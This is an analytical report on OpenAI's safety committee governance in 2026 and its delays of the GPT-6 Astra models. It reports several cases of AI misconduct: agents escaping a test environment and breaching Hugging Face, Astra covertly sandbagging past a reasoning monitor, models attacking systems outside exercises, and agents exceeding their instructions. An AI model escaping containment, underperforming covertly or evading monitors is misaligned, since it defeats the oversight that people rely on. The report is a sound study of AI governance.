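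The memorandum called for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" could mean in office in October 2025, which would require an existing director to leave the company's board, or in office at the deadline, which would let OpenAI add someone new. *OpenAI Report Card*, though critical of OpenAI, accepted that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. It called the appointment the "bare minimum" because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

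The appointment makes a larger difference on the committee. If its other members have not changed, two of its five now sit only on the nonprofit's board, compared with one of four before, and the committee has gained a second AI researcher. Christiano should be able to question technical evidence that a less specialized director might accept. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

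The nonprofit's announcement is the closest thing to a public reply to the coalition's criticisms. In it, the nonprofit said the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, and that governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The announcement did not cover the committee's staff or its past requests for delays.

As of early December 2026, no annual report on the mission is publicly known. The natural reading of "at least annually" is that the report is now late, but the memorandum sets no calendar date for the first one, so OpenAI might argue that it has more than a year from the restructuring. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when and how the committee had delayed releases, what resources the committee had, and which decisions its approval right covered. The memorandum requires none of these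 details, so OpenAI could meet its obligations with a report that doesn't name the models the committee asked it to delay.

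## Delays announced by OpenAI, June to November 2026

In May, Kolter testified about delays that OpenAI had not publicly linked to the committee. Over the next few months, the company postponed three models and paused part of its training, and this time it publicly explained why.

The first postponement came in June, when OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, making some users wait longer than others. The request does not show who at OpenAI agreed to it or whether the committee had a view. OpenAI rated the model High in both biology and cybersecurity, so under the Preparedness Framework the committee was responsible for overseeing the model's safeguards regardless of the request.

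### The committee and the Hugging Face incident

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on July 21 and updated the post through July 29. The post mentions the committee three times. OpenAI wrote that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, that the company was regularly briefing the committee on strict new controls in the research environment, and that the committee would go over the findings with the Safety Advisory Group when the review was complete. When other AI executives demanded more details, an OpenAI spokesperson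 responded that the review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

Apart from Kolter's testimony, these statements are the best public evidence of what the committee did in 2026. They show that it followed an emergency as it unfolded. OpenAI acknowledged that the new controls came "at the cost of research velocity" and said it was also briefing the committee on their impact. But the committee could have received those briefings whether it demanded the controls, approved them or only heard about them.

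OpenAI published its findings on August 26. In its technical report on the incident, the company wrote that the investigation and the fixes had been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes", and described the committee as providing independent board-level oversight. That passage does not mention anything the committee asked for or decided.

It is also unclear whether the committee knew about earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents communicating in unintended ways and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue. The leaders who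 handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant the agents' communication was. If those leaders had not received the information, a committee of part-time directors probably had not either, though OpenAI could have briefed the committee separately.

In June, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, the late-May signs would have given the committee a reason to ask how the model behaved when a task seemed impossible. The signs came from research models, so they were not direct evidence about GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the break-in.

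The power to delay releases could not have prevented the incident, because the main model was not intended for release. The committee would have had to rely on Delaware's terms, which also cover model development. The Preparedness Framework was less useful, because it required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical.

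### The August slowdown and the release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have Critical cyber capability. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI told Axios the same day that it was slowing the model's release. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In June, by contrast, the White House had requested the delay.

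On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of projects involving Astra were waiting to meet a stricter security standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that most research, product work and deployment continued.

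Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development because of safety concerns. That is consistent with Kolter's testimony, which was about delays to models, not pauses in training. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This may be true of the safeguards as a whole, but the company later wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. The committee was overseeing the review of that incident and receiving briefings on the new controls, so it was much more closely connected to the training pause than OpenAI's announcement of the pause suggests.

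Altman justified the slowdown by writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to suggest that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but OpenAI said the reason was that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability.

More testing supported the precaution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Without expert guidance, Astra took 29 hours to break into a build of a web browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target,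 so the case for the Critical rating depended heavily on OpenAI's own experts.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the slowdown became public. The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. If it had planned to launch in mid-August, for instance, the delay was about three weeks.

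OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the judgment that the safeguards were good enough to "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination", both informed by an internal Safeguards Report. This is the decision path in the Preparedness Framework. The card does not mention the safety committee, even though this was the first release of a Critical model and followed a month of public delay.

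A committee member who read the test results could have found reasons to ask for more time. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, and this had become harder. In one test, OpenAI told models to deliberately score badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, but Astra less than 11 percent of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra trying to underperform covertly. This matters for release decisions because OpenAI uses test scores to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. The test does not show that Astra would hide its abilities without being told to.

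Some outside results also called for caution:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises. The model attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not address internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, compared with the 15 days METR had with o3 and o4-mini. It found little misbehavior, but considered this weak evidence because its time was short and Astra often recognized that it was being tested.

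OpenAI answered that the model's own alignment matters more than monitoring, and that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reasonable argument for releasing Astra rather than continuing to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but a weaker one against waiting another month. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to state more clearly that an absence of failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable elsewhere.

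OpenAI also wrote that it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It did not publish the limit or say who would enforce it. The committee would be a natural choice, since the limit would constrain management.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorized behavior. The Wall Street Journal first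 reported the decision, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

Reports differed on whether this was a delay or a cancellation. The Associated Press called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, also wrote that OpenAI would not release the model, and attributed this to its failure to stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, five to nine weeks after the announcement. If GPT-6.1 never came out, both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI abandoned one version and users waited longer for an improved Astra.

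According to the public account, researchers raised the concerns and the head of a safety team explained the decision, so on the available evidence this was a management delay. OpenAI disclosed more than usual by naming the model and describing the problem, but it did not publish the standard the model had to meet. Without the test results for both models, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed GPT-6.1's problem before releasing GPT-6.2 or accepted more risk. It is not known whether the committee took part in either decision.

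The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 did not stop other launches. OpenAI had released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22. On September 29, the day after it announced the hold, it launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and work for long periods with little supervision. OpenAI said it based these releases, too, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination. In one test of dots, monitors flagged the agents for moderately exceeding their instructions in 8.6 percent of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent when there were ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches in that test. OpenAI therefore did not treat persistence alone as a reason to stop a launch, and its decision on GPT-6.1 must have depended on how far or how often the model overstepped.

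### Management's decision or the committee's

OpenAI mentioned the committee often when it discussed the incident and not at all when it explained its decisions on Astra.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's statement | Safety and Security Committee | Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21–29 | Post on the incident | Oversees the review, receives briefings, will go over the findings | Will go over the findings |
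| July 24 | Spokesperson quoted by Fortune | Oversees the review | Not mentioned |
| August 18 | Post on pacing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| August 26 | Technical report on the incident | Provides independent oversight | Assesses models and safeguards, advises leadership |
| August 26 | Post summarizing the incident | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| September 1 | *Path to Astra* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
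| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra system card | Not mentioned | Made a recommendation on safeguards |

One explanation is that management now delays models itself, so the committee doesn't have to. The dates support this for Astra. OpenAI reached its finding about the model on August 7 and told Axios about the slowdown the same day, which left the committee little time to study the finding and ask for a delay. Management also had to follow the framework's rule on Critical models. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, told reporters that the slowdown broadly fit the framework.

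The slowdown was also expensive, which suggests that management took the risk seriously. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek. But public anger over the incident and pressure from Washington also gave management reasons to act, and it may be less willing to delay a model without that scrutiny.

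Two developments among OpenAI's safety staff make it harder to rely on management alone. The first is the disputed report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which had worked on catastrophic risks. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage from the OECD, places the change after the Hugging Face incident, while *OpenAI Report Card* places it shortly before. According to the OECD summary, OpenAI gave the team's duties to other groups. The Astra system card includes a long set of tests under the Preparedness Framework, which supports the claim that the work continued, but it cannot show whether the staff doing that work kept the same independence or influence. This directly affects the safety committee, which depends on the company's tests.

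David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. In an essay about the pace of launches, he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, Digital Market Reports reported that month. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because his job gave him a close view of how OpenAI prepares its launches. OpenAI could fairly point to its delays of Astra and GPT-6.1, but it could still be moving too quickly on its other models, with three sets of launches in September alone.

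Alternatively, the committee may have influenced these delays out of public view. According to Kolter, its questions had often delayed models before, without any announcement. In July, the committee was receiving regular briefings on the controls OpenAI had to put in place before resuming much of its work. For example, management could have planned to restart the large training run in mid-August, then moved it to August 28 because the committee asked for proof that the new network controls worked. OpenAI could still have published the same posts.

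OpenAI's posts of August 18 and September 1 do not mention the committee, but this is only weak evidence that the committee did not insist on the August slowdown. The posts also do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, which certainly had a part in the Astra decision, and OpenAI left the committee's review of o1 out of that model's system card. Still, OpenAI had cited the committee in July when its safety practices were under attack. If the committee had insisted on the slowdown, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, because showing that independent directors had stopped a model would have answered many of its critics.

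The evidence suggests that the Astra slowdown came from management and the decision on GPT-6.1 came from researchers. The committee is more likely to have affected how long the August pause lasted and what OpenAI had to do before ending it. That would fit the briefings and Kolter's description of how the committee usually caused delays, but no public document confirms it.

The committee's role in writing the rules may be easier to observe. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) presented the revision as part of OpenAI's response to the incident. Under the April 2025 version, management decides on such changes. A new version could require the committee's approval before OpenAI releases a Critical model or resumes training after a serious incident. It could also require OpenAI to record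 that approval in the system card, which would show the committee's part in future decisions without revealing its deliberations.
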